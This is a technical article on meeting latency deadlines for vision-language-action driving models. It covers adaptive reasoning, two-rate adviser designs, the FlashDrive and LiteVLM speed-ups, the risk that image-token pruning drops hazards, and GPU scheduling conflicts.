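Alpamayo 2 Edge targets a new chip, but many cars on the road have older ones. On 30 November 2026 the Chinese carmaker Xpeng introduced TuringPAI, which is meant to run its second-generation VLA model on cars with two NVIDIA Orin-X chips. *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (Sia, 2026) describes two parts to the work.

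The first is a smaller vision encoder, distilled from a larger one called TuringViT. Its early layers are convolutions, which detect edges and outlines and shrink the image with little computation. Transformer layers then relate distant regions to each other, such as a pedestrian and the lane ahead. Finally, a set of learned queries collects the features that matter for driving from all cameras and recent frames. These queries can limit the token count as cameras are added. For example, seven cameras with four frames each and 160 tokens per image would produce 4,480 tokens. Replacing them with 448 queries would leave the backbone a tenth as much to process in prefill. The risk is that the encoder drops a small, distant object, which the backbone cannot then recover.

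The second part is XNRT, Xpeng's inference software. Xpeng's engineers designed it together with the model, so that it merges operations and chooses the precision of each calculation to suit the chip.

Xpeng's claimed speed-up of "up to" 40 times on Orin can't be checked against a deadline, because the announcement gives neither the baseline model nor the resulting latency. The only absolute figure in Sia's account is that a conventional VLM with billions of weights takes "several seconds" per run on an Orin-X. If that were the baseline and the factor applied to latency, four seconds would become 100 ms and eight seconds 200 ms. The factor may instead refer to runs per second, which two chips can raise without making any single run faster.

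Xpeng already sells a VLA for weaker hardware. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that this Lite version, made with distillation and learned token compression, was in mass production by September. The full version's on-board model grew by a factor of 3.5, yet Xpeng says the system responds 300% faster, though it again gives no latency in milliseconds.

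### Reasoning on every frame or only on some

A car's model can generate reasoning text on every frame, only when a scene seems to need it, or in a slower process that runs alongside the planner. The following example uses a backbone the size of Alpamayo 2 Edge's, decoding one token at a time, and assumes that everything except the text takes 60 ms. With adaptive reasoning, the second option, the model generates 16 tokens on one frame in ten and one token on each of the rest.

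| When it reasons | Usual frame | Slowest frame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 204 ms | 204 ms | 204 ms |
| Adaptive | 69 ms | 204 ms | 83 ms |
| In a parallel process | 60 ms or more | 60 ms or more | 60 ms or more |

Adaptive reasoning cuts the average time per frame by more than half but doesn't speed up the slowest frame. Like Xiaomi-Drive-o1's scheduler, it frees GPU time on easy roads without making the deadline easier to meet. The parallel design can produce the path before the reasoning text is finished, but the two processes share memory bandwidth, so the path takes at least 60 ms.

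AutoVLA, from 2025, is the main precedent for the adaptive design. It learned a fast mode that outputs only a path and a slow mode that reasons first, and reinforcement learning then discouraged reasoning in routine scenes. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports that AutoVLA took 9.31 s with the path written as text, 3.95 s with special action tokens, and 1.31 s after reinforcement learning. Those times depend on the hardware, but the more compact output format cut latency by a factor of 2.4, and reinforcement learning cut it by a further factor of 3. Curious-VLA, which reasons every time, took 1.57 s in the same comparison, only 20% longer than the adaptive model, so keeping the output short can reduce latency almost as much as skipping the reasoning.

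### Recognising a hard scene before reasoning about it

The weak point of adaptive reasoning is that the model has to recognise a hard scene before reasoning about it. A model that hasn't detected a child between two parked cars will probably label the street as routine and skip the reasoning that might have led it to detect the child. Leiphone reports that no separate risk detector has been disclosed for Alpamayo 2 Edge, so the same backbone appears to both judge whether a scene is hard and reason about it.

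The training labels may add to the problem because they centre on moments when the recorded driver changed course or speed. A driver who passes a concealed school exit at a steady, cautious speed produces no such moment, even though the model should reason about the scene.

Even a good recogniser of hard frames misses many of them. Suppose one frame in 100 is hard, and the model reasons on 95% of those. At ten frames a second, it skips 18 hard frames an hour. These misses are likely to cluster, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and produce the same mistake. If the misses were random, the next frame would usually correct the mistake a tenth of a second later.

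Researchers also find it hard to tell where reasoning helps. In *SAGE-Drive*, Rong, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter driving model on 1,497 recorded scenes, with and without reasoning. Reasoning brought the model's path closer to the human driver's in 53.5% of scenes and moved it further away in 46.5%. Neither the car's speed nor the scene reliably predicted whether reasoning would help. Across three frames from the same clip, the effect of reasoning matched no more often than expected by chance.

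They then trained a predictor to pick the scenes where reasoning would help most:

| Strategy | Scenes with reasoning | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0% | 1.528 m |
| Random choice | 20% | 1.525 m |
| Predictor | 20% | 1.519 m |
| Always reason | 100% | 1.514 m |

The predictor provided 64% of the benefit with a fifth of the reasoning, but the whole benefit was 1.4 cm. Reasoning was also so slow in these tests that most scenes became eligible for it only as the time limit approached 22 s. The tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether reasoning prevented or caused any collisions.

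That 1% gain looks small next to the result in *Alpamayo-R1*, where reasoning cut the error on hard scenes by about 13%. But the two studies used different scenes and made different comparisons. NVIDIA's team compared two models, one of them trained on explanations, while Rong and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a single model. Part of NVIDIA's gain may therefore come from training on explanations rather than from generating them in the car. Xiaomi's results also suggest this, since its jointly trained model drove better even when it skipped the causal-reasoning task. If this is right, a carmaker could train a model on plenty of reasoning and leave most of it out at run time.

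One way to make the choice of when to reason safer is to have a separate system make it. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) does this for robots by using a separate estimate of task complexity to trigger reasoning, without changing the VLA. In a car, an independent lidar detector could trigger reasoning whenever it found an object near the planned path. Another way is to change what the model writes. *CAR-VLA* (2026) reserves long reasoning for complex, low-risk scenes. In high-risk scenes, the model writes only a brief note about the threat, because these scenes leave the least time.

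### A slow process beside a fast one

A two-rate design avoids the choice by running the slow model all the time. DriveVLM-Dual established this design in 2024. *SWIFT* (2026) describes it as a VLM passing trajectory guidance at a low rate to a planner that runs faster. But a coarse path contains little of what the VLM extracted from the scene, and a planner trained separately may not use the path well.

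*AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written guidance with the VLM's internal state. It pairs a 4-billion-weight VLM that interprets the scene with a 1.6-billion-weight network that plans. The VLM processes recent images and stores the resulting keys and values in a KV cache. At every planning step, the smaller network processes the newest camera and lidar data, and each of its layers attends to the stored keys and values together with its own. When the VLM finishes a new pass, the new cache replaces the old one.

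Preparing the cache took 80.3 ms and planning took 37.0 ms, so running both at every step took 117.3 ms. Reusing the cache cut this to 37.0 ms, or 63.0 ms with an extra stage that refines the path. The VLM still has to prepare the cache, though. Ten planning steps a second with a fresh cache each time would need 1.17 s of computation per second, which is impossible on one processor. With one refresh a second, the total falls to 0.45 s. Writing out an explanation would add to that, because the 80.3 ms covers only the cache.

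The researchers also tested the planner with a cache that was one second out of date. Its average path error over three seconds rose from 0.322 to 0.324 m. The change was small partly because the planner still had current images, and partly because the test, on recordings from the nuScenes dataset, demands little understanding of the scene. In the same comparison, a small network that relies on the car's own motion had an average error of 0.35 m, although its paths hit other road users more often (0.37% of cases against 0.07%). The test therefore doesn't show that a one-second-old cache is harmless when something suddenly changes. AutoMoT also describes models of this size as still resource-intensive for today's in-vehicle computers.

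### Advice that arrives 700 ms after the scene has changed

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s towards a van blocking its lane, and the VLM advising its planner takes one second per answer.

- **0 s:** The camera captures the frame that the VLM will use. The van is 40 m ahead and the oncoming lane is empty.
- **0.3 s:** An oncoming car comes into view 90 m away, also travelling at 15 m/s.
- **1.0 s:** The advice arrives: "Pass the van."

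The advice was right for the frame it came from, but in the 700 ms before it arrived, the gap between the two cars shrank by 21 m, to 69 m. If passing takes three seconds in the oncoming lane, the cars will need another 90 m, so following the advice would cause a head-on collision.

The planner first needs to know how old the advice is. The advice is 1.0 s old, counted from the camera frame as plan age is. If the software timestamps it when the VLM finishes, it will look new. The planner also has to correct any positions in the advice for the car's own movement since that frame. The van was 40 m ahead in the frame and is now 25 m ahead.

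An age limit is the simplest way to discard old advice, and the limit can depend on what the advice permits. A planner might accept "pass" for half a second and "slow down" for several seconds, because wrongly slowing down usually does less harm than wrongly passing. But age is only a rough guide to whether advice is still safe. Advice one second old may still be good on an empty road, while in this case even advice 0.8 s old could be fatal.

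Checking the reason for the advice is more reliable. If the VLM also outputs the condition it relied on, such as "oncoming lane clear for 90 m", the planner can test that condition against the latest detections. Here it finds a car at 69 m, so it discards the advice and slows down behind the van. This check works when the advice is in words or structured fields, but not with AutoMoT's cache, whose numbers contain no condition that a planner could check.

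For guidance in that form, *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to decide at every frame whether to query the slow model, reuse the stored guidance or drop it. The network's inputs are the current scene, its similarity to the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. The system also caps how long guidance can be reused.

They tested it on AsyncDriver, a planner that takes advice from a 13-billion-weight language model. On difficult simulated scenarios, the score rose by 2.28 points to 67.28, and average latency fell by about 60%. In one scenario, the car had a collision when the language model ran on every frame, but not when it ran on only three of about 150 frames. For part of that drive, even up-to-date advice made the driving worse. The researchers also tried running the model at fixed intervals on 14 types of scenario. The best interval ranged from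 every frame to every 50th frame, and for one type the car did best with no advice. A planner should therefore be able to ignore bad advice as well as old advice.

The slow model's output can also be made to cover the period when the planner will use it. *SWIFT* extends its predictions to cover the interval between updates plus the measured delay. If updates come once a second and each takes 0.7 s, the prediction has to reach 1.7 s beyond the captured frame. This helps with traffic that is already visible and moving predictably, but it would not have revealed the oncoming car, which was out of sight when the camera captured the frame.

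### One integrated model or two processes

An integrated model is simpler to reason about because its explanation and path come from the same frame, so there is one plan age to check and no outdated advice. It needs only one backbone in memory, and developers can train it on its driving as a whole, as NVIDIA did in AlpaGym. But any text the model generates before a path delays that path, so the backbone has to be small enough to meet the planning deadline in the worst case. The VeriFine results also show that a path doesn't necessarily follow from its explanation.

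With two processes, the planner can meet a short deadline while a larger model runs more slowly. An 8-billion-weight adviser that needs half a second to write 16 tokens is too slow for the 340 ms planning deadline but fits the one-second deadline for advice. If the adviser stops responding, the car still has a planner. Separation can also preserve the larger model's general knowledge. Training AutoMoT's VLM on driving data raised its score on a test of planning questions from 18.2 to 67.8, but lowered its accuracy at counting objects in everyday pictures from 81.4% to 52.4%. AutoMoT therefore leaves the VLM unchanged and puts the driving skills in the smaller network.

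Running the adviser and planner as two processes takes more memory than running one, and because they share a GPU, the adviser can slow the planner down unless the software prevents it. Testing is also harder, because engineers have to test the same scene with fresh, old, missing and wrong advice. AutoMoT reduces the mismatch between adviser and planner by training the planner to use the VLM's internal features, but its two networks still run at different rates and produce outdated context.

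The deadline is a good basis for choosing between designs. If a small model can reason and plan within it on the car's own chip, under full load, the integrated design avoids a class of timing faults. Alpamayo 2 Edge's published latency suggests this is now possible on DRIVE Thor for short explanations. If the car needs longer reasoning or a bigger model, or has an older chip, the reasoning has to run in a slower process, and the planner has to be safe without it.

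## Shortening each stage of inference

Engineers can often make a driving model several times faster without switching to a smaller one. Much of its running time is spent repeating calculations it made a tenth of a second earlier, waiting for the CPU, or making refinements that barely change the path. The most detailed public example is FlashDrive, a set of techniques that Li and colleagues applied to the 10-billion-weight Alpamayo 1.5. On an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, FlashDrive cut the time to produce one path from 717 to 151 ms.

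### Profiling

Shortening inference starts with timing encode, prefill, decode and action separately. An ordinary clock in the program gives misleading results because the CPU queues work for the GPU and moves on before the GPU has finished. Engineers instead put markers called CUDA events into the GPU's queue, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each one. *VFlash* (2026), a study of faster decoding, placed these markers around each stage of a driving model, ran the model five times to warm it up, then timed ten passes over five scenes. Its timings include gaps in which the GPU waits for the CPU. Timings in a car should include these gaps too, because they delay the plan.

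For the unmodified Alpamayo 1.5, encoding took 87 ms, prefill 165 ms, decoding 272 ms and the action head 193 ms. Decoding was the slowest stage, but the other three together took 445 ms, so a large speed-up requires shortening several stages.

Comparing each stage's time with the least time the hardware allows shows where better software could help. Alpamayo 1.5 decoded 56 tokens a second, or 17.7 ms per token. Reading its roughly 16.5 GB of 16-bit backbone and output weights at the card's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s takes 9.2 ms, so nearly half the decoding time was spent on something other than reading weights. The action head's eight passes need at least 20 ms for memory reads but took 193 ms.

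Engineers have to profile their own model on their own chip because the share of time spent on each stage varies. *ASENA* ran a robot-navigation model on Jetson Thor, where decoding took 81% of the time, compared with 38% for Alpamayo 1.5 on the workstation card. Cutting the list of tokens the navigation model could output from 152,596 to 768, enough for its movement commands, reduced decoding from 847 to 694 ms. A model that has to produce explanations in words would need a much longer list.

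The table shows how each FlashDrive technique changed the profile. Li and colleagues first applied the system optimisations, then tested three further techniques one at a time on top of them. Times are in milliseconds. The last two columns give the path error in metres over 6.4 s, for a single predicted path and for the best of six.

| Version | Encode | Prefill | Decode | Action | Total | One path | Best of six |
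|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87 | 165 | 272 | 193 | 717 | 1.705 | 0.767 |
| System optimisations | 41 | 188 | 171 | 114 | 513 | 1.673 | 0.770 |
| + cache reuse | 12 | 60 | 171 | 114 | 356 | 1.697 | 0.791 |
| + speculative decoding | 41 | 187 | 58 | 115 | 401 | 1.633 | 0.777 |
| + skipped action steps | 41 | 188 | 174 | 48 | 450 | 1.536 | 0.812 |
| All three | 12 | 59 | 58 | 48 | 176 | 1.563 | 0.850 |
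| All three, quantized | 12 | 47 | 45 | 47 | 151 | 1.573 | 0.844 |

### CUDA graphs and kernel fusion

A neural network runs on a GPU as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. During decoding, many kernels finish so quickly that the GPU has to wait for the next launch. A CUDA graph records the whole series and replays it with a single launch.

Kernel fusion merges several kernels into one. In each backbone layer, software often uses three kernels to compute the queries, keys and values, and two more at the start of the feed-forward part. Merging each group reduces these launches from five to two per layer. For a 36-layer backbone generating 16 tokens, that removes about 1,700 launches.

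Together, these two optimisations cut the total time from 717 to 513 ms without changing what the model computes. Decoding time fell to 11.2 ms per token, close to the 9.2 ms limit. Prefill did not speed up, because it consists mostly of large multiplications that already keep the GPU busy. It became 23 ms slower, which Li and colleagues attribute to normal variation between runs. But prefill also took 187 to 188 ms in the two other tests with the same prefill software, so the slowdown looks real. An engineer might do better to keep the original prefill code.

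A graph replays the same operations on data of the same size, so inputs of varying length need padding or several graphs. *Thinking in Streaming Video* (2026), which presents a model that reasons about video as it arrives, records only decoding as a graph and launches prefill normally.

### Reusing results from overlapping frames

Alpamayo 1.5 takes a four-frame window from each of four cameras, so when the window moves forward by one frame, the model has already processed 12 of the 16 images. FlashDrive encodes only the four new images and keeps the KV cache for the other 12, so prefill handles about 640 image tokens instead of 2,560.

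Alpamayo's input must list all the frames from one camera, then all those from the next, so FlashDrive inserts each new frame's tokens at the end of its camera's group. The older tokens then move to new positions. The backbone marks a token's position by rotating its key through an angle, so a key stored after rotation would have the wrong angle on the next run. FlashDrive therefore stores the keys unrotated and rotates them on each run.

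The cached results are still only approximate. In a full run, the second camera's older frames come after the first camera's newest frame in the input, so their keys and values depend on that newest frame. The cached keys and values were computed before it existed.

This mismatch harms the path more than the text. According to Li and colleagues, each word of the explanation depends mainly on recent tokens, while the action head draws on the entire cache. They compared three ways of dealing with it:

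| Version | One path | Best of six |
|---|---|---|
| No cache reuse | 1.72 m | 0.77 m |
| Cache reuse, no retraining | 2.04 m | 0.96 m |
| Cache reuse, action head retrained | 1.73 m | 0.79 m |
| Cache reuse, backbone retrained | 4.69 m | 2.98 m |

The action head was retrained by running the model through a series of frames with cache reuse, so that errors built up as they would in a car, and then adjusting the head's weights using only the path from the last frame. Retraining the backbone instead made the paths far worse than not retraining at all.

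FlashDrive's timings are based on exactly one new frame per camera arriving between runs. At ten frames a second, one or two arrive during a 151 ms run. Encoding and prefilling one set of new frames takes 59 ms, so processing all ten sets would take 0.59 s of every second. That would leave time for about 4.4 plans a second, compared with the reported 6.6. The car could skip frames, but the images would then be further apart in time than those in the training data.

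The cache is also empty at start-up and may be unusable after a camera fault. In either case, the model has to process the whole window, which took 157 ms longer in the tests before quantization. A deadline has to allow for these slower runs.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by designing a model for streaming from the start. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) describes a driving model that reads only the current frame from each camera and short summaries of earlier frames. Frames can arrive at irregular intervals, and the software corrects the summaries for the car's movement. Training and driving use the same procedure, so there is no mismatch to repair.

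*Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives Alpamayo a longer memory by summarizing older images. The method keeps roughly the latest second of images in full, at 1,280 tokens, and compresses the preceding four seconds into 144 tokens. Without compression, the five seconds would take 6,400 tokens.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding adds a small network, the drafter, which predicts the next several tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass, so the chip reads the large model's weights once per group instead of once per token.

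Suppose the drafter proposes "slow down for the parked van", with one token per word, and the large model would have written "slow down for the cyclist". The software keeps the four matching words, adds the large model's own choice, "cyclist", and discards the rest, so one pass produces five tokens. *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains that the final text is the same as in ordinary decoding if the large model always picks its most likely token. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, a different acceptance rule preserves those probabilities.

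The speed-up is approximately:

speed-up ≈ tokens per pass × (time of an ordinary pass) ÷ (time to draft + time to check)

FlashDrive's drafter has two layers and proposes eight tokens at once, using a method from *DFlash* (2026). Li and colleagues trained the drafter on examples from about 60,000 driving clips. The large model accepted an average of 5.6 tokens at a time, and decoding ran 2.9 times as fast as with the system optimisations alone. By the formula, drafting and checking together took about 1.9 times as long as an ordinary pass.

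A drafter that proposed 16 tokens at a time got about eight accepted, but latency barely changed because drafting and checking took longer. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) also treats accepted length as an intermediate measure, since speed depends on the software and how busy it is. For example, the speedup shrinks when the chip handles many requests together.

Alpamayo's explanations suit this method because they are short and follow a template. The lane layout, nearby vehicles and the car's own motion also leave few plausible continuations.

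Speculative decoding may still produce slightly different output from ordinary decoding. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions in vLLM and found that the same prompts sometimes gave answers of different lengths, even when the model always picked its most likely token. Changing the number of simultaneous requests had the same effect even without a drafter. They attribute both to tiny rounding differences in GPU arithmetic. An assessor therefore can't treat every difference in wording as a bug.

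According to *VSpark* (2026), earlier speculative methods for VLAs accept a drafted token that differs from the large model's choice if it is close enough. If those tokens encode a path, this changes where the car goes, so the developers have to test its driving again.

### Why the running time varies with the scene

The time speculative decoding takes depends on how predictable the model's text is. In *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Dinh, Khan and Salim (2026) trained drafters for Alpamayo 1. In a typical 17-token explanation, the large model accepted about 80% of the first few drafted tokens, in phrases such as "the car is". Acceptance fell to about 50% around the action word, such as "slowing" or "yielding", and recovered towards the end.

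The best drafters tested relied less on the images. A change in how the drafter encodes positions cut its attention to image tokens from 85% to 71% of the total, leaving more for the car's recent motion and the text so far. Tokens per pass rose from 4.49 to 5.16. Past motion predicts routine driving well, but it can't reveal a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. In that case the drafter is likely to guess wrong, which delays the car's plan.

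The following example estimates the effect on the quantized FlashDrive, assuming 16 tokens of text, 16 ms to draft and check each group, and 106 ms for the other stages.

| Tokens per pass | Passes | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 32 ms | 138 ms |
| 5.6 (measured average) | 2.9 | 45 ms | 151 ms |
| 4 | 4 | 64 ms | 170 ms |
| 2 | 8 | 127 ms | 233 ms |
| 1 | 16 | 254 ms | 360 ms |

In the last row, where every guess is wrong, the model misses the 340 ms deadline calculated earlier for motorway speed. It takes even longer if an unusual scene also needs a longer explanation.

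Research on other tasks suggests that speculative decoding will tend to be slower on rare scenes. Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, gave language models the same school mathematics problems in several languages. Acceptance rates were 13% lower in the slowest language than in the fastest, and speed-ups were smallest where the drafter predicted the text poorly. A drafter used for driving has the same weakness on scenes that are rare in its training data.

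The evidence from driving is limited. One drafter built by Dinh and colleagues averaged 6.99 tokens per pass on one test set and 7.41 on another from a different annotation source, so unfamiliar data doesn't always slow it down. But neither average shows how it performs in the rarest scenes. The fourfold speed-ups the researchers report are also theoretical, calculated from accepted lengths and the relative time drafting takes.

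Engineers can limit the variation by capping the length of the explanation and returning to ordinary decoding after several bad guesses. They should also time hard scenes separately.

### Skipping steps in the action head

In these tests, Alpamayo's action head refined the path in eight equal steps, each of the form:

path(next) = path + ⅛ · velocity

Here "velocity" means the direction and size of the change the head makes to the path during refinement. Computing it takes a full pass through the head.

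Li and colleagues found that the velocity changes sharply in the first and last steps but hardly at all in between. They interpret the early steps as setting the path's broad shape, such as the lane or turn, and the last ones as fitting it to the road and to what the car can physically do. FlashDrive computes a new velocity in the early and late steps and reuses a stored one for four steps in the middle. The time for the action stage fell from 114 to 48 ms.

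The average error of a single path fell from 1.673 to 1.536 m, while the error of the best of six rose from 0.770 to 0.812 m. This suggests that the six paths became more alike. A typical path was closer to the human driver's, but the set was less likely to include a very good one. That could matter for a planner that chooses among candidates, because it needs distinct options, such as braking or going round an obstacle.

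The skipped steps seem to have made the single path better. Li and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from retraining the action head for cache reuse, but in their table, cache reuse with the retrained head made the single path slightly worse, at 1.697 m.

### Four-bit weights with eight-bit activations

FlashDrive's last step stores the backbone's weights in 4 bits, which mainly speeds up decoding, and uses 8-bit activations for multiplication, which mainly speeds up prefill. The action head stays in 16 bits because small numerical errors there would directly alter the planned path.

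Prefill fell from 59 to 47 ms and decoding from 58 to 45 ms. Shrinking the weights to a quarter of their size would speed up ordinary decoding much more, but speculative decoding had already cut the number of passes to about three, so memory reads no longer took up most of the time.

### Did the faster model drive as well?

With all the optimizations switched on, the error of the best of six paths rose 10%, from 0.767 m to 0.844 m, while the error of a single path fell 8%. Both figures come from 12,000 overlapping windows taken from only 100 clips, so they provide much less evidence than 12,000 independent samples would.

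Li and colleagues also let both versions drive 100 clips in the AlpaSim simulator:

| Share of clips with | Alpamayo 1.5 | FlashDrive |
|---|---|---|
| A collision | 19% | 15% |
| Car off the road | 41% | 32% |
| Wrong-lane event | 45% | 51% |

The drop in collisions is too small to show an improvement. If the runs are independent, the difference of four percentage points has a margin of error of about ten points. Both versions drove the same clips, which could allow a more precise comparison. But even if FlashDrive had avoided four collisions and caused no new ones, a result that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. Reliably detecting a difference of this size with independent runs would take about 1,400 clips for each version.

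The wrong-lane rate went up, although the measure can be unreliable near junctions. Successive plans were more consistent, which should make driving smoother. The test found no large loss of safety, but it could easily have missed a small one.

### The result on Jetson Thor

All the times so far are from a workstation card. Li and colleagues also ran FlashDrive on Jetson Thor, which has the same memory bandwidth as the DRIVE Thor vehicle computer:

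| | Unmodified | FlashDrive | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 3.77 s | 0.94 s | 4.0 times |
| Six candidate paths | 14.6 s | 1.52 s | 9.6 times |

At 0.94 s per run, a car could take up to 1.9 s to respond to a new obstacle and would travel 57 m in that time at 30 m/s. With the earlier assumptions about braking and a clear view of 120 m, this model could plan for speeds up to about 25 m/s, or 22 m/s if it produced six paths. It would be much too slow to handle a vehicle cutting in, which left only about 0.2 s to respond in the tests described earlier.

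The result may be worse with live cameras. At ten frames a second, nine or ten frames arrive during each 0.94 s run, so a four-frame window shares no frames with the previous one. Cache reuse would then save nothing, unless the chip also processed the frames between plans or developers retrained the model on images further apart in time. FlashDrive makes a 10-billion-weight model more practical as a slow adviser, but a planner on this hardware needs fewer weights, as in Alpamayo 2 Edge.

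### LiteVLM on DRIVE Thor

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *LiteVLM*, measured a similar combination of techniques on DRIVE Thor itself. Their 2-billion-weight VLM answers questions about scenes from six cameras. Three additions reduce the work:

- **Camera-patch selection.** A small network reads the question and chooses the relevant parts of the camera views before the vision encoder runs. On average, it keeps 3.5 patches out of 12.
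- **Token selection.** A second small network, based on the VLM's first language layer, drops the less useful tokens from the remaining patches. Its training labels gave extra importance to tokens showing pedestrians and vehicles.
- **Speculative decoding.** A one-layer drafter raises the output to 3.8 tokens per pass.

| Version | Input tokens | Vision | Prefill | Decode | Total | Answer score |
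|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLM | 3,214 | 137 ms | 163 ms | 230 ms | 530 ms | 0.662 |
| Speculative decoding only | 3,214 | 137 ms | 163 ms | 121 ms | 422 ms | 0.662 |
| LiteVLM | 858 | 45 ms | 54 ms | 104 ms | 214 ms | 0.660 |
| LiteVLM in FP8 | 948 | 29 ms | 40 ms | 84 ms | 163 ms | 0.645 |

The totals for LiteVLM include 10 ms for the two selection networks. The full system was 2.5 times as fast as the original when run in 16-bit form and 3.2 times as fast in FP8, but FP8 also lowered the score by about 2.5%. These are averages for answers of about 14 tokens, so they don't show how long the slowest answers took.

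Patch selection suits questions such as "What is in front of the car?" because the wording indicates which camera is relevant. A planner's instruction is the same on every frame, so it can't indicate that a cyclist is approaching from the left. If the selection network leaves out the left camera, the vision encoder never receives the cyclist's image. The measured speed-up therefore applies to answering questions and wouldn't carry over safely to planning a path.

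### When pruning image tokens could remove a hazard

Visual token pruning, which drops some of the image tokens, is the riskiest of these techniques because a distant pedestrian takes up very little of the input. Alpamayo's images are 448 by 280 pixels, and each of an image's 160 tokens covers 28 by 28 pixels. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 m tall and 50 m away is about 13 pixels high and 4 wide, small enough to fit inside one token. Software that keeps a quarter of the tokens has to rank that token in the top 40 to retain it.

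*ST-Prune* (Sha, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping image tokens can go badly wrong and that a text score can be misleading. The paper tests several methods on DriveMM, a driving VLM whose language backbone has 8 billion weights, keeping 25% of the image tokens. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Locating objects | Classification | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 22.3 | 69.8 | 24.7 |
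| VisPruner | 1.9 | 62.2 | 30.1 |
| DivPrune | 0.0 | 64.3 | 33.2 |
| PACT | 0.0 | 21.1 | 22.5 |
| ST-Prune | 24.3 | 69.7 | 25.7 |

With VisPruner and DivPrune, the model lost almost all ability to locate objects, yet its caption scores went up. Those two and PACT are general-purpose methods for single images. Sha and colleagues designed ST-Prune for driving. It favours recent frames and parts of the scene that change, and removes overlap between neighbouring cameras' views. When ST-Prune kept only 10% of the tokens, the model's location score fell to 19.7.

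Part of the accuracy lost to pruning comes from losing track of where the remaining tokens belong. In *Nüwa*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut a general VLM's image tokens from 576 to 128. Its score for finding a described object fell from 58.3 to 10.3 with one pruning method and to 4.5 with another, VisionZip. Spreading the remaining tokens' positions over the full original range raised VisionZip's score to 21.4. Most of the loss remained, so correct positions alone don't make heavy pruning safe.

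Pruning methods can also misjudge which tokens matter:

- Many methods drop tokens that receive little attention in an early layer. *Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) found that some of the dropped tokens would have been among the most attended later on.
- One widely used attention-based method, FastV, also favours tokens near the end of the input. *Prune2Drive* (2025) reports that it kept many duplicate tokens from the rear cameras while missing critical objects.
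- Others look for pixels that change between frames. *ActPrune* (2026) points out that this becomes unreliable when the camera moves, as it does in a car. A hazard on a collision course can also stay at almost the same place in the image until it is close.
- Methods that try to keep one token per object can miss very small or low-contrast objects, according to *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025).

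A model may miss an object after token pruning without any sign of the error. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to identify some bananas in a small part of a kitchen picture. It answered correctly with all its tokens, but answered "none" when it kept only 11% of them. If the missed object were a child at the roadside, the planner might not slow the car.

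Better methods adjust the number of tokens for each camera according to the scene. *MVPruner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car facing a red light. Removing three unimportant views left the model's decision unchanged, but removing the front view led to an unsafe one. With 10% of the tokens, the method scored 72.1 for risk assessment, compared with 67.7 for FastV and 73.8 for the unpruned model. Prefill ran 3.8 times as fast. The risk assessment scores are averages for written answers, so they don't show how often the model missed a small hazard.

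Light pruning does less harm but also saves less time. In LiteVLM's tests, using FastV to keep about 70% of the tokens barely changed the answer score but cut total time by only 10%. Pruning also saves less once a model reuses its cache. FlashDrive's quantized prefill takes 47 ms, so removing three-quarters of the remaining tokens could save at most about 35 ms. For a planner, it makes sense to try cache reuse first, because it keeps all the images.

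Pruning tokens is easier to justify in a cabin assistant or in a model whose suggestions a separate planner checks. If the planner also needs pruning, the software could keep every token near the planned path and every token in which a separate detector finds something. Engineers should then measure how often the pruned model misses small hazards at each distance.

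## Sharing the GPU so that urgent tasks finish on time

A model that meets its deadline on an otherwise idle chip may miss it in the car, where detection, tracking and the cabin assistant use the same GPU and memory. Adding up the tasks' running times doesn't reveal the problem, because a GPU with enough total time for every task can still be busy when an urgent one needs to run.

### What the tasks compete for

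A GPU does its arithmetic in units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The Jetson Orin Nano has 8, the AGX Orin 16 and Jetson Thor 20. The CPU sends kernels to the GPU through queues called streams, and the GPU divides each kernel into blocks and places them on the SMs. Once started, a block normally runs to the end unless the driver switches the whole GPU to another process. An urgent kernel therefore has to wait until enough SMs are free.

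The tasks also compete for cache, where one task's data can push out another's, and for memory bandwidth, which programs on the CPU also need. Giving a task high priority doesn't prevent this. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of GPU scheduling for a self-driving bus, ran a camera detector alongside a lidar detector. The camera detector had the higher priority, but its 95th-percentile latency still rose by 30%.

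### A GPU with 19% of its time free can still miss deadlines

Suppose a detector needs 12 ms of GPU time every 33 ms and a VLM needs 45 ms every 100 ms. Each has to finish before its next run is due. The share of GPU time they use, called utilisation, is:

12/33 + 45/100 = 0.81

The detector can wait up to 33 − 12 = 21 ms and still finish on time. But 30 of the VLM's 45 ms are prefill, which in this example the GPU can't interrupt. If a camera frame arrives just after prefill starts, the detector waits 30 ms and finishes after 42 ms, which is 9 ms late. Giving the detector top priority doesn't help, because priority only determines which work starts next.

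A detection is late whenever its frame arrives in the first 9 ms of a prefill. Three detector periods take 99 ms, so the two schedules drift apart by 1 ms per VLM run. About nine VLM runs in a row each delay one detection, and then no detection is late for about 2.4 s. If the frames came exactly 33⅓ ms apart, the schedules would not drift. The detector would miss either none of its deadlines or every third one, depending on when the two programs started, so a car could pass a test after one start-up and fail it after the next.

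### Splitting the prefill into chunks

Chunked prefill processes the input tokens in chunks and lets urgent work run between chunks. With three 10 ms chunks, the detector waits at most 10 ms and finishes within 22 ms.

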